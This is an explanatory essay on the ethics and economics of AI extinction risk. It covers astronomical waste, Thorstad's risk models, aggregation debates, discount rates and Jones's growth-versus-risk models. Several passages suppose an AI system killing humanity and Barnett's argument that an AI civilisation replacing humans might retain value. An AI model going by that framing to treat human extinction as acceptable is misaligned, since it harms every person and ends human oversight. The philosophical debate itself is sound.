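| Kills everyone with drones or pathogens | Extremely bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Worse still, because the future is lost too | Extremely bad while it happens, but the resulting state is better |

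Torres doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone and, with some qualifications, holds an equivalence view. On that view, the case for preventing a violent extinction is still very strong, since no other catastrophe could kill more people. Such an extinction could also cause a special kind of despair, because people could no longer comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

Some definitions of humanity complicate the further-loss view. Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include an AI system that killed every human being. If so, the murder of eight billion people would not count as human extinction. Someone who values the human species would still think everything had been lost, but someone who values the future mainly for the good lives in it might even think little of its value had been lost, provided the AI's own life was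 good.

### What this means for a risky technology

Whether to develop a technology now or wait until it is safer depends greatly on whether possible future people count. Suppose waiting would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On an impersonal view, Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people makes this cut worth 100 trillion lives in expectation. If waiting only postpones the benefits, hardly any loss to the people who wait could outweigh that.

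If only existing people count and they have forty years left on average, the same cut is worth 4.8 months of life to each of them, or 3.2 billion years in total. But while they wait, some will die of diseases that the technology would have cured. Waiting is worthwhile if these deaths reduce the average person's remaining life by three months, but not if they reduce it by six. The losses from catastrophe and from delay are then measured in the same unit, and neither is so large that it settles the question.

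## Does the number of possible future people settle the matter?

On an impersonal view, if 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, waiting for a safer technology is much better than haste. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached the same conclusion from much larger numbers, which at first seem to favour haste.

Bostrom supposed that our descendants could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> people could live at once. If each lived for a century, each century of delay would mean 10<sup>23</sup> fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second. For simulated people running on computers powered by the stars, he estimated the loss at about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

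Bostrom argued that making settlement more likely matters more than rushing to develop technology to avoid these losses, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled period would last a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses 1% of it, which is as much as we gain by raising the chance that it ever happens by one percentage point. He concluded that a one-point cut in risk is worth a delay of over ten million years. The population cancels out of this comparison, so the result is the same whether the supercluster holds 10<sup>23</sup> people or far more. The population matters only when we weigh the future against the interests of people alive now.

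The title refers to the cost of delay, but later writers often use the phrase for the loss of the whole future, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. The argument needs six premises:

1. A good life adds value even if the person would otherwise never have existed, and it counts equally whenever it comes.
2. The values of separate lives add up, and we ought to do whatever has the highest expected total.
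3. If humanity survives its present dangers, it has a good chance of lasting for an extremely long time.
4. Delay postpones the good period without shortening it much.
5. Extinction loses the whole of that period, because nothing of similar value would take humanity's place.
6. People today can change the chance of reaching it, and the change will last.

Longtermism rests largely on arguments of this kind. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version, on which far-future effects mostly determine which option is best and which we ought to choose. According to *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025), they expect at least 100 trillion future people and consider a quadrillion more reasonable. Even with the lower number, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth about 100 million lives.

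### What if the danger never ends?

Thorstad accepts the impersonal view and expected value but doubts that survivors would have billions of years ahead of them. His *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts with a model in which every century that humanity survives is worth *v* and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *W* be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century, gains *v*, and then faces the same prospect again. So

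*W* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *W*), which gives *W* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Removing this century's risk while leaving all later risks alone would make the future worth *v* + *W*, a gain of exactly *v*, whatever *r* is. If the risk is 20% per century, the future's value rises from four centuries to five. If the risk is 0.1%, it rises from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is the same because a higher risk per century means a larger chance of losing the future this century, but also a shorter future to lose.

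In this model, a high risk of extinction is no reason to give its prevention more weight, although people who think extinction is likely usually treat it as one. A higher risk also makes a cut of a fixed size less valuable. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is half a century's value if the risk starts at 2% but only five years' value if it starts at 20%. If a settled supercluster also faced a 20% risk every century, Bostrom's acceptable delay would shrink from ten million years to about five years.

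Growth in the value of future centuries strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If value rises with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as the present one, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. A supercluster could hold more than ten trillion times today's population, but light takes tens of millions of years to cross it, and at a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving even 13,500 years is below one in ten trillion.

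Thorstad shows how this changes a published estimate of the value of preventing biological catastrophes. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of such catastrophes by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for the next million years. In one of their models, each year of life saved cost $18 to $50. If humanity also faces other dangers, so that the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

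The value of reducing the risk is again very large if the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk is *r* this century and then falls permanently to *s*. The future is now worth (1 − *r*)*v*/*s*, and removing this century's risk adds (*r*/*s*)*v*. If the risk falls from 20% to 0.1%, the gain is worth 200 centuries. If it falls to one in ten million, the gain is worth two million centuries. Under this assumption, believing that the present risk is high does strengthen the case for reducing it.

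Many longtermists believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", a phrase they take from the astronomer Carl Sagan. But their argument also requires this period to be short. *High risk, low reward* calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century until the period ends.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
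|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend should go to great lengths to survive it, but if they faced that chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad thinks there is little support for the claim that the time of perils will be short. Those who fear new technology say it has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but technology will keep advancing, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would make the risk thousands of times smaller. A world government, for example, would have only twenty times as many people to protect as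 a country with 5% of the world's population has now.

He sets aside the possibility that superintelligence might end the dangerous period by managing every other risk. If it did, the period could be over within decades, and most of the remaining danger would come from how superintelligence arrives.

Uncertainty about later risk also favours longtermists. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. It also points out that a constant risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, humanity's expected survival is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years. That average is 5,500 years,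 over half of what the lower risk alone would imply and more than five times what the higher risk would.

The same averaging applies to the time of perils. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the risk will fall after this century from 20% to one in ten million. That possibility alone makes removing this century's risk worth 20,000 centuries. Every threshold philosophers have proposed for ignoring small probabilities is well below 1%. Thorstad's calculation shows that the large numbers depend on a particular view of the future, but rejecting them altogether requires great confidence that this view is wrong.

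### Ten patients and a hundred million strangers

Curran grants that reducing long-term risks may do the most good in expectation. She asks whether it follows that we ought to do it, or even that we may. Her main example is about a philanthropist called Arthur, who can fund one of two things:

- **Medical treatment.** Ten patients will certainly die without it and will almost certainly live with it.
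- **AI security research.** A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal AI catastrophe in their lifetimes. Arthur's money would cut this to five in ten million.

The research lowers expected deaths from 100 to 50, so it saves 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment. A full aggregator would therefore fund the research. The country's inhabitants represent future people, whose prospects we can usually improve only slightly.

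On the ex ante view, each patient has nearly a whole life at stake. Each inhabitant's chance of survival rises by one in two million, which is worth about ten minutes to someone with forty years left. Those who reject all aggregation must therefore choose the patients. Those who accept limited aggregation must first decide whether such small claims are relevant to a claim to be saved from certain death. Curran applies Voorhoeve's test, under which a smaller claim is relevant only if the person who has it may put it first. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but he would be wrong to stay where he is. By this test, the inhabitants' tiny risks don't count against the patients' deaths.

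The ex post view seems more promising, since it is based on the deaths that will occur. If each inhabitant's risk were independent, the research would almost certainly prevent dozens of deaths, and Arthur could justify his choice to the patients by pointing to those deaths. But the risk is shared, so the catastrophe kills either everybody in the country or nobody. Arthur is almost sure that funding the treatment would not lead to anyone else's death. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million possible claims by the five-in-ten-million difference Arthur can make to the risk, and again finds them too weak to count.

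Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that we could decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. The inhabitants' claims would then count, since they are claims against death, and together they would outweigh the patients' claims. She replies that this order would also forbid a flight path that saves many passengers a lot of time, because of the tiny risk that a plane will fall on the one inhabitant of a remote island.

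Francis's proposal avoids both results by separating what makes a claim count from what lets it exclude other claims. The islander's expected loss is too small to stop the passengers' time from counting. The inhabitants' claims count against the patients' because the harm the inhabitants face is death. Someone who accepts his proposal can therefore permit the flights and still tell Arthur to fund the research, so Curran's conclusion holds for many forms of limited aggregation but not all.

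Marina Moreno reaches a similar conclusion in her article for Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022), starting from the view that numbers never count in themselves. That view seems at first to favour the far future. If we should help whoever has the strongest individual claim, and most people have yet to be born, the worst-off person who will ever live is probably one of them. The difficulty is that we can rarely be confident of helping that person. Moreno compares two cases:

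- **The ship.** A thousand people are aboard a ship that may sink and kill them all. You can lower the chance of this by one in a thousand.
- **The disease.** A thousand people have a deadly disease. You can lower each person's chance of dying by one in a thousand, independently of the others.

Both acts save one life in expectation. Trying to save the passengers has a one in a thousand chance of saving anybody, while helping the patients has about a 63% chance. Moreno thinks this difference gives opponents of aggregation a reason to help the patients but not the passengers. Extinction resembles the ship case, since it affects all later generations at once.

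Present people sometimes agree to a policy of saving the greater number because each has a better chance of being in the larger group. Moreno notes that they can't make such an agreement with future generations, since people alive now already know which group they belong to.

Both philosophers leave room for exceptions. Moreno allows that opponents of aggregation can support work on extinction risks if it is likely enough to succeed. Curran says future people's claims are weak because we can change their prospects so little, not because the risk is low to begin with. This matters for decisions with much larger effects than Arthur's. If delaying AI for a year lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would change the risk 20,000 times as much as he can. You could probably refuse to take a 1% risk of death to save a stranger's life, so claims to a reduction this large would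 count on Voorhoeve's test, at least for people already alive.

The argument also puts present people ahead of future people only when those present have a lot at stake, as patients who will otherwise die do. If Arthur's alternative were to save each inhabitant five minutes, the research would take priority even without any aggregation, because each could expect ten minutes of life from it.

Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have claims, as living people do. Those who deny that someone who never exists can have a claim will give the far future even less weight. But she doesn't treat her result as a clear victory over longtermism, because the same reasoning would count against much present spending on natural disasters, and she thinks a plausible theory should at least permit us to reduce such risks. She suggests that perhaps no theory can both permit this and forbid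 letting one man die so that enough train passengers arrive on time.

### Would an AI civilisation count?

Bostrom's calculation works well for an asteroid that leaves the Earth lifeless. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, argues that it doesn't work for AI. An AI system able to destroy humanity would presumably outlast it, and might build its own civilisation and settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not leave the universe empty.

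If Barnett is right, the 10<sup>23</sup> lives don't affect the comparison, which is then between the danger to people alive now and the longer and better lives that AI might give them. He adds that the two are linked, since a system powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to transform medicine. He still thinks some delays would be worthwhile, depending on how much they lowered the risk.

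The usual reply is that the AI systems might not be conscious. A galaxy of technologically advanced machines that feel nothing would contain no welfare, and Bostrom has compared such a world to a Disneyland without children. He defines an existential catastrophe to include the permanent and drastic loss of a desirable future, so this outcome would qualify even though intelligence survived. Barnett answers that valuable lives need not depend on biological cells, and that sophisticated artificial agents could have such lives too.

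Consciousness would not be enough, however, because the systems might be conscious but miserable, or might fill the galaxies with a few simple experiences that we would think worth very little. Even a small doubt matters with numbers this large. Suppose there is a 99% chance that an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one and a 1% chance that it would be worth nothing. Replacement then has an expected loss of 1% of the value of the human future. For 10<sup>23</sup> people, that is equivalent to 10<sup>21</sup> lives, more than a hundred billion times the number of people alive today.

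But that calculation of impersonal value would favour replacement if there were even a small chance that the AI civilisation would be much better than ours, and no comparable chance that it would be worse. Few people would accept this as a reason to let eight billion people die. Anyone who relies on astronomical numbers therefore needs a view about which civilisation would be better, and there is hardly any evidence on that question.

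### Can anyone predict effects over millions of years?

Barnett also objects that nobody can foresee the distant consequences of a policy. Experts disagree about what a housing law will do over the next twenty or thirty years, even with plenty of data. Nobody would accept a devastating war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. He thinks we should likewise judge AI policy by its near-term effects, the only ones we can predict with any reliability.

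Most effects of our actions probably fade or become impossible to trace. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, argues that existential catastrophes are an exception, because they could happen in our own time, would rule out recovery, and are preventable. We can know that an extinction this decade would still matter in a million years without predicting anything else about that time, though we have to believe that humanity's future would be good on balance.

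Ord's framework also helps to separate kinds of progress. He draws the value of humanity's situation at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. Suppose that we could bring every kind of progress forward by one year. The effect depends on what eventually ends humanity:

- **If the end date is fixed**, for example by the death of the Sun, we skip a year at today's level and gain a year at the final level, which may be much higher.
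- **If the end moves forward too**, for example because humanity sooner or later invents something that kills everyone, we skip a year at today's level and gain nothing in return.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The best songs come sooner, but the listener hears one fewer song. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad, because if the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile in expectation as long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is fixed.

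Changing how long humanity lasts is usually worth much more than advancing progress. If the future lasts a million years, most of it at a level far above today's, a one-year advance adds about one year at that level, even if the end date is fixed. Raising the chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, which is equivalent to 12,500 one-year advances. This comparison assumes that survivors would have about a million years ahead of them, which Thorstad disputes.

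Permanently improving how well humanity lives can be as valuable as improving its chance of survival. Making every later year 1% better is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by 1% of its present level. Ord mentions better values as an example, if humanity's values will at some point become fixed. But the improvement must be one that would never have happened otherwise. A scientist who makes a discovery that someone else would have made ten years later has only brought progress forward, even if people use the discovery forever.

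Barnett similarly says that those who want to delay AI must show that a delay would put humanity on a lastingly better course, not just postpone a transition to a world run by AI. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction. A year's delay that leaves the risk at 10% gives people another year before the danger but doesn't improve the chance of a long future. If researchers use the year to lower the risk to 9%, the benefit could last as long as humanity does. Judging whether they would succeed requires predicting only a few years of research, rather than millions of years of history.

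A delay can also add danger, because humanity would spend the extra year exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and other threats that superintelligence might have helped to prevent. If those threats carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut a 10% risk from AI by more than about 0.09 percentage points to improve the chance of survival.

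## Should the welfare of later generations count for less?

Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future people outweigh everyone alive today only if their welfare isn't discounted too heavily for coming later. Governments routinely discount later costs and benefits, giving them less weight than earlier ones. In mid-2026, HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, was using a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first thirty years, so £1 million of benefits thirty years away counted as about £356,000.

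Only half a percentage point of that 3.5% means that later welfare matters less. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, break the figure down. Another two points are there because later people will probably be richer, and one point is for catastrophic risk. Leaving that last point aside, the calculation follows the Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

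*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

- ***r*** is the social discount rate, the yearly return that a riskless project must earn to be worth paying for out of today's consumption.
- ***g*** is the yearly growth of consumption per person.
- ***η*** measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *η* = 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If *η* = 2, it does a quarter as much.
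- ***δ*** is the rate of pure time preference, at which welfare itself loses weight only because it comes later.

The term *ηg* is a reason to discount goods. If consumption grows by 2% a year and *η* = 1, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are, and a pound will do them a seventh as much good. A planner who cared equally about everyone would therefore sacrifice £1 today only if it brought them at least £7. But a year of healthy life isn't worth less because the person living it is rich, so the Treasury leaves *ηg* out of its 1.5% discount rate for health. Extinction destroys lives as well as goods, so its importance depends mainly on *δ*.

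Even a small *δ* has a large effect over centuries. The last column of the table assumes that population and welfare stay at today's level for ever, so the whole future is worth 1/*δ* years at that level.

| *δ* | Weight of welfare 100 years away | 500 years away | Value of an endless future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 1,000 years |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 200 years |
| 1.5% | 22% | 0.06% | 67 years |
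| 3% | 5% | 0.00003% | 33 years |

If welfare is discounted at 1.5% a year, the next forty years make up nearly half the total value of an endless future in which welfare stays constant. A population ten trillion times the size of ours, living 2,000 years from now, would count for about as much as ours does today.

### Is being later a reason to matter less?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that the time at which someone lives cannot affect how much their happiness matters. Ramsey agreed, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Parfit raised the question in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, where one of his examples was accidental deaths from escaped radiation. In 1992, he and the economist Tyler Cowen asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. With a *δ* of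 1.5%, the dessert could outweigh the death, because discounting over 2,000 years would divide the death's importance by ten trillion.

Most moral philosophers find this persuasive, but Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, thinks it overlooks special relationships. He cares more about his wife than about strangers without believing that strangers have a lower moral status. People may similarly care most about their children, less about their grandchildren, and less still about each generation after that. Parfit had objected that such ties make no difference when we inflict grave harms. Mogensen replies that if a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it towards one, you have a much stronger reason not to divert it when that one person is your own child.

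But kinship can't justify a constant discount rate. The extra concern we have for our descendants comes on top of what we owe to any stranger, so a distant descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive now. At 1.5% a year, a benefit to one of us would count for as much as the same benefit to 1,710 people living in 500 years. We could accept that only if we also counted one of us for at least as much as 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He thinks a future person should probably never count for less than 1/500 as much as one of us. Even at that minimum, 10<sup>16</sup> future people would count for as much as 20 trillion living ones, or 2,500 times the present population. Kinship therefore does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction.

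It also gives nobody a reason to favour present strangers over future ones. A Canadian with no relatives in Bangladesh has no closer tie to the people living there now than to those who will live there in a century. Mogensen thinks this matters less for decisions humanity makes together, which he says include regulating AI risks, because everyone born later will be descended from someone alive now.

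A different objection is that *δ* = 0 asks too much of the present generation. Money saved today can grow and benefit every later generation, so an impartial planner will want people to save a great deal. In the simplest growth model, all income comes from capital with a constant return *r*, and a society that saves a share *s* of its income grows at *g* = *sr*. Putting this into the Ramsey rule gives

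*s* = (1 − *δ*/*r*)/*η*.

If *δ*, the discount rate on later people's welfare, is zero and *η*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1.5, people should save two-thirds of their income. The economist Kenneth Arrow reached the same figure and found it unacceptable. With a 5% return, raising *δ* to 1.5% lowers the share to 47%. But raising *η* to 3 lowers it to a third even if *δ* is zero, because a planner with a higher *η* is less willing to take from early, poorer generations for the sake of later, richer ones. Parfit replied that if there is a limit to what one generation must sacrifice, we should state that limit instead of claiming that later people matter less.

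Freeman and Groom test the same intuition with a hospital. In an economy without growth or risk, a planner with *δ* = 0 doesn't care whether people get the hospital now or in a thousand years. If *δ* is 0.5%, one hospital now is worth about two in 140 years. Most of us would want the hospital now, although it is hard to ignore the risk that one promised in a thousand years would never be built.

The remaining argument for discounting appeals to what people want. In experiments with small sums and short delays, people often discount at around 30% a year. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, perhaps we should respect their impatience even if it is irrational. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019) compares this impatience to supporting the Knicks, a basketball team. Caring about the Knicks is hard to justify,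 but a theory based on preferences doesn't require a justification. The post limits the argument to trade-offs within one life. When the earlier and later benefits would go to different people, neither person's preferences about their own life can settle the trade-off.

### Discounting for the chance of extinction

Even people who reject pure time preference usually accept that later people may never exist. If humanity faces a constant yearly risk *h* of extinction, its chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. Weighting later welfare by that probability has the same effect as adding *h* to *δ*, although it doesn't imply that later welfare is less valuable. Nicholas Stern, who led the British government's review of the economics of climate change, set *δ* at 0.1% for this reason alone. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* extends the idea to other outcomes that an economic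 model leaves out.

Small differences in this rate reflect very different beliefs about the chance of extinction. According to Freeman and Groom, a rate of 0.1% a year means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, 0.7% means 50%, and 1% means 63%. They also warn against confusing the risk of extinction with a country's death rate, since ordinary deaths leave other people alive to enjoy later benefits.

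Adding *h* to the discount rate is a useful shortcut when a choice doesn't affect the risk, such as whether to build a bridge. It fails when the choice changes the risk. Suppose a safety rule would halve the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, without changing how well people live if humanity survives. An analyst who discounts at 0.1% both with and without the rule will find no benefit, even though the rule doubles humanity's expected survival from 1,000 years to 2,000. The reasoning is circular because the right rate depends on whether we adopt the rule, which is what the analyst is trying to decide. Freeman and Groom recommend modelling the risk directly in such cases.

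A constant rate also describes a short time of perils poorly. A 5% risk of extinction over the next decade is about 0.5% a year. If that rate continued, humanity would have a 0.6% chance of surviving for a thousand years, compared with 95% if the danger ended with the decade and no other threat followed.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Stern's 2006 review called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus thought this too hasty, mainly because he discounted the damage from climate change much more heavily. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives the two overall rates, and Mogensen gives the values of *δ*. The figures for *ηg* are the overall rates minus *δ*.

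| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| *δ* | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| *ηg* | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| *r* | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Present value of $1 of damage in a century | 25 cents | 1 cent |
| Recommendation | Deep cuts now, at a cost of about 1% of world output a year | A modest carbon price that rises over time |

Nordhaus chose his discounting parameters to match the returns that investors earn. He said this implied no approval of how income is distributed, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what sea creatures eat. He also accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire" by imposing a utilitarian ethic on the world. One reply is that people who haven't been born don't take part in markets, so market returns are weak evidence of what we owe them. We also can't tell from a market return how much of it is due to impatience and how much to expected growth or risk.

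More than half of the gap between the two rates comes from *ηg*, which applies to losses of crops and buildings but not to extinction. Without *ηg*, Stern and Nordhaus still disagree widely about extinction, because an endless future is worth 1,000 years on Stern's *δ* and 67 on Nordhaus's. A 2023 version of Nordhaus's model lowers *δ* to 1%, which makes that future worth 100 years.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

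Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting. Zero was their most common answer for *δ*, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. They agreed more about the overall discount rate. Their median answer was 2%, and over three-quarters found that figure acceptable.

Philosophers gave overall rates similar to the economists', but for different reasons. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked 46 philosophers the same questions. Only 29 replied, and about half of those gave any numbers. Their median *δ* was zero, but they tended to choose a higher *η* than the economists, which brought their median overall rate to 2.4%. When Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put each group's median views into Nordhaus's model, the recommended policies were almost the same, with a ton of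 carbon dioxide costing society about $220.

This agreement doesn't extend to extinction, because a higher *η* can't make up for a lower *δ* when the loss is of lives. At the economists' median *δ*, an endless future is worth as much as 200 undiscounted years, while at the philosophers' median its value has no limit.

A survey for the Treasury review in early 2026 again found a median *δ* of 0.5% among 68 respondents, though the median among nine invited experts was 0.1%. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping *δ* at 0.5% and lowering the overall rate for ordinary projects to 3%. For pandemic preparedness and other projects that help most in a disaster, they recommend 1.5%. Beyond 125 years, they recommend that officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of using a standard rate.

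Uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant dates. In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone who is unsure about future interest rates should average the weights they imply, rather than the rates themselves. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average weight is equivalent to a single rate of 2.8% over ten years, 1.7% over a hundred and 1.1% over five hundred. A rate of 5% gives the distant future almost no weight, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case.

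The Treasury adopted declining discount rates in 2003. Freeman and Groom, using British data going back to 1830, still find a case for declining rates, but with a smaller decline. They would lower the yearly rate to 2.5% after thirty years and to 2.25% after seventy-five.

If Weitzman's method is applied to *δ*, someone who is 90% confident that *δ* should be 1.5%, and gives a 10% chance to zero, would give people living in 500 years about 10% of full weight, instead of the 0.06% that a rate of 1.5% alone would give. But over a long enough period, the lowest rate almost entirely determines the weight, however unlikely people think it is to be correct. This resembles the problem of fanaticism, except that the small probability is that a moral view is correct, rather than that a vast reward will occur.

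### Speed and safety

Discounting can favour haste because it reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Suppose that waiting a year for a safer technology would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, but would deprive everyone of benefits worth six months of life. If population and welfare would otherwise stay constant for ever, the lower risk is worth 0.01/*δ* years of life per member of the population, where *δ* is the annual discount rate. That comes to ten years if *δ* is 0.1%, eight months if it is 1.5% and four months if it is 3%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at 0.1% and 1.5%, but not at 3%.

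Discounting can also be a reason to launch superintelligence later, even for people who care only about their own lives, because it shrinks the value of benefits that arrive late. Suppose superintelligence would either kill someone with forty years left or let them live for a thousand. If every year counts equally, the gamble is worth taking at any risk of death below 96%. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, the forty years count as about 30 and the thousand as about 67, so the risk would have to be below about 55%.

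## How much extinction risk is faster economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. Growth offers extra consumption, which matters less to people who already have plenty. This differs from risking one's life for a longer one, where the possible gain and loss are both measured in years of life.

In Jones's simplest model, a planner can switch on an AI system that makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. If the planner switches it off, growth stops too. The 10% is about five times the US growth rate over the past 150 years. Jones made up the 1% as an illustration. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays constant afterwards.

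Let *g* be the growth rate, *h* the yearly risk and 1 the present level of consumption. After *T* years of AI, consumption is *c* = *e*<sup>*gT*</sup> and the chance of survival is *e*<sup>−*hT*</sup>. If *u*(*c*) is the welfare from living a year at consumption *c*, and death counts as zero, the planner chooses *T* to maximise

*e*<sup>−*hT*</sup> *u*(*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>).

Running the system a little longer puts all of *u*(*c*) at risk, which costs *h* × *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost has risen to equal the gain:

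*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*)*c*) = *g*/*h*.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of $10 million, or $250,000 a year for someone with forty years left to live. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. That is below the threshold of ten, so the planner should switch the system on and run it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

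How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with *γ*, which is the same as *η* in the Ramsey rule. The table shows three curves, each fitted to the starting value of six.

| | *γ* = 1 (log utility) | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare from a year of life | 6 + log *c* | 7 − 1/*c* | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*<sup>2</sup>) |
| Value of that year, in years of consumption | 6 + log *c* | 7*c* − 1 | 6.5*c*<sup>2</sup> − 0.5 |
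| Consumption when the value reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times | 1.27 times |
| Years of AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

In Jones's figures, a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction to make everyone fifty-five times richer if they survive. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the rule falls to 5, which is less than a year of life is already worth. The planner should then never switch the system on, whichever of the three curves is correct.

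A richer society should risk less for further growth because its people have more welfare to lose and benefit less from extra consumption. If *γ* = 2, a year of life gives 6 units of welfare today and could never give more than 7, however much people consumed. Unlimited wealth would therefore be worth at most a one-in-seven chance of death. In his 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones remarks that people with high living standards need more years to enjoy what they have more than they need a fourth flat-screen television.

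The same reasoning applies within a society. If *γ* = 2 and AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate, someone who consumes half the American average should want to run the system for about eleven years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average should not want to run it at all.

### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI system that speeds up growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones therefore builds a second model, in which the planner either adopts AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may fall by half. The table gives the highest risk at which the planner should adopt AI.

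| | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For the two more sharply curved utility functions, halving the death rate matters far more than making consumption infinite. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would destroy. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the 1% death rate acts as another percentage point of discounting. A constant level of welfare is then worth 1/0.02, or fifty, years of it. At a death rate of 0.5%, it is worth about sixty-seven years. That improvement alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction, since a 75% chance of sixty-seven years is worth about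 fifty.

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption, but raises it if AI also reduces mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with *γ* = 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, partly because the birth rate stays constant in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. Jones also gives a simpler example without this growth, in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. A utilitarian who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%, because the population would double.

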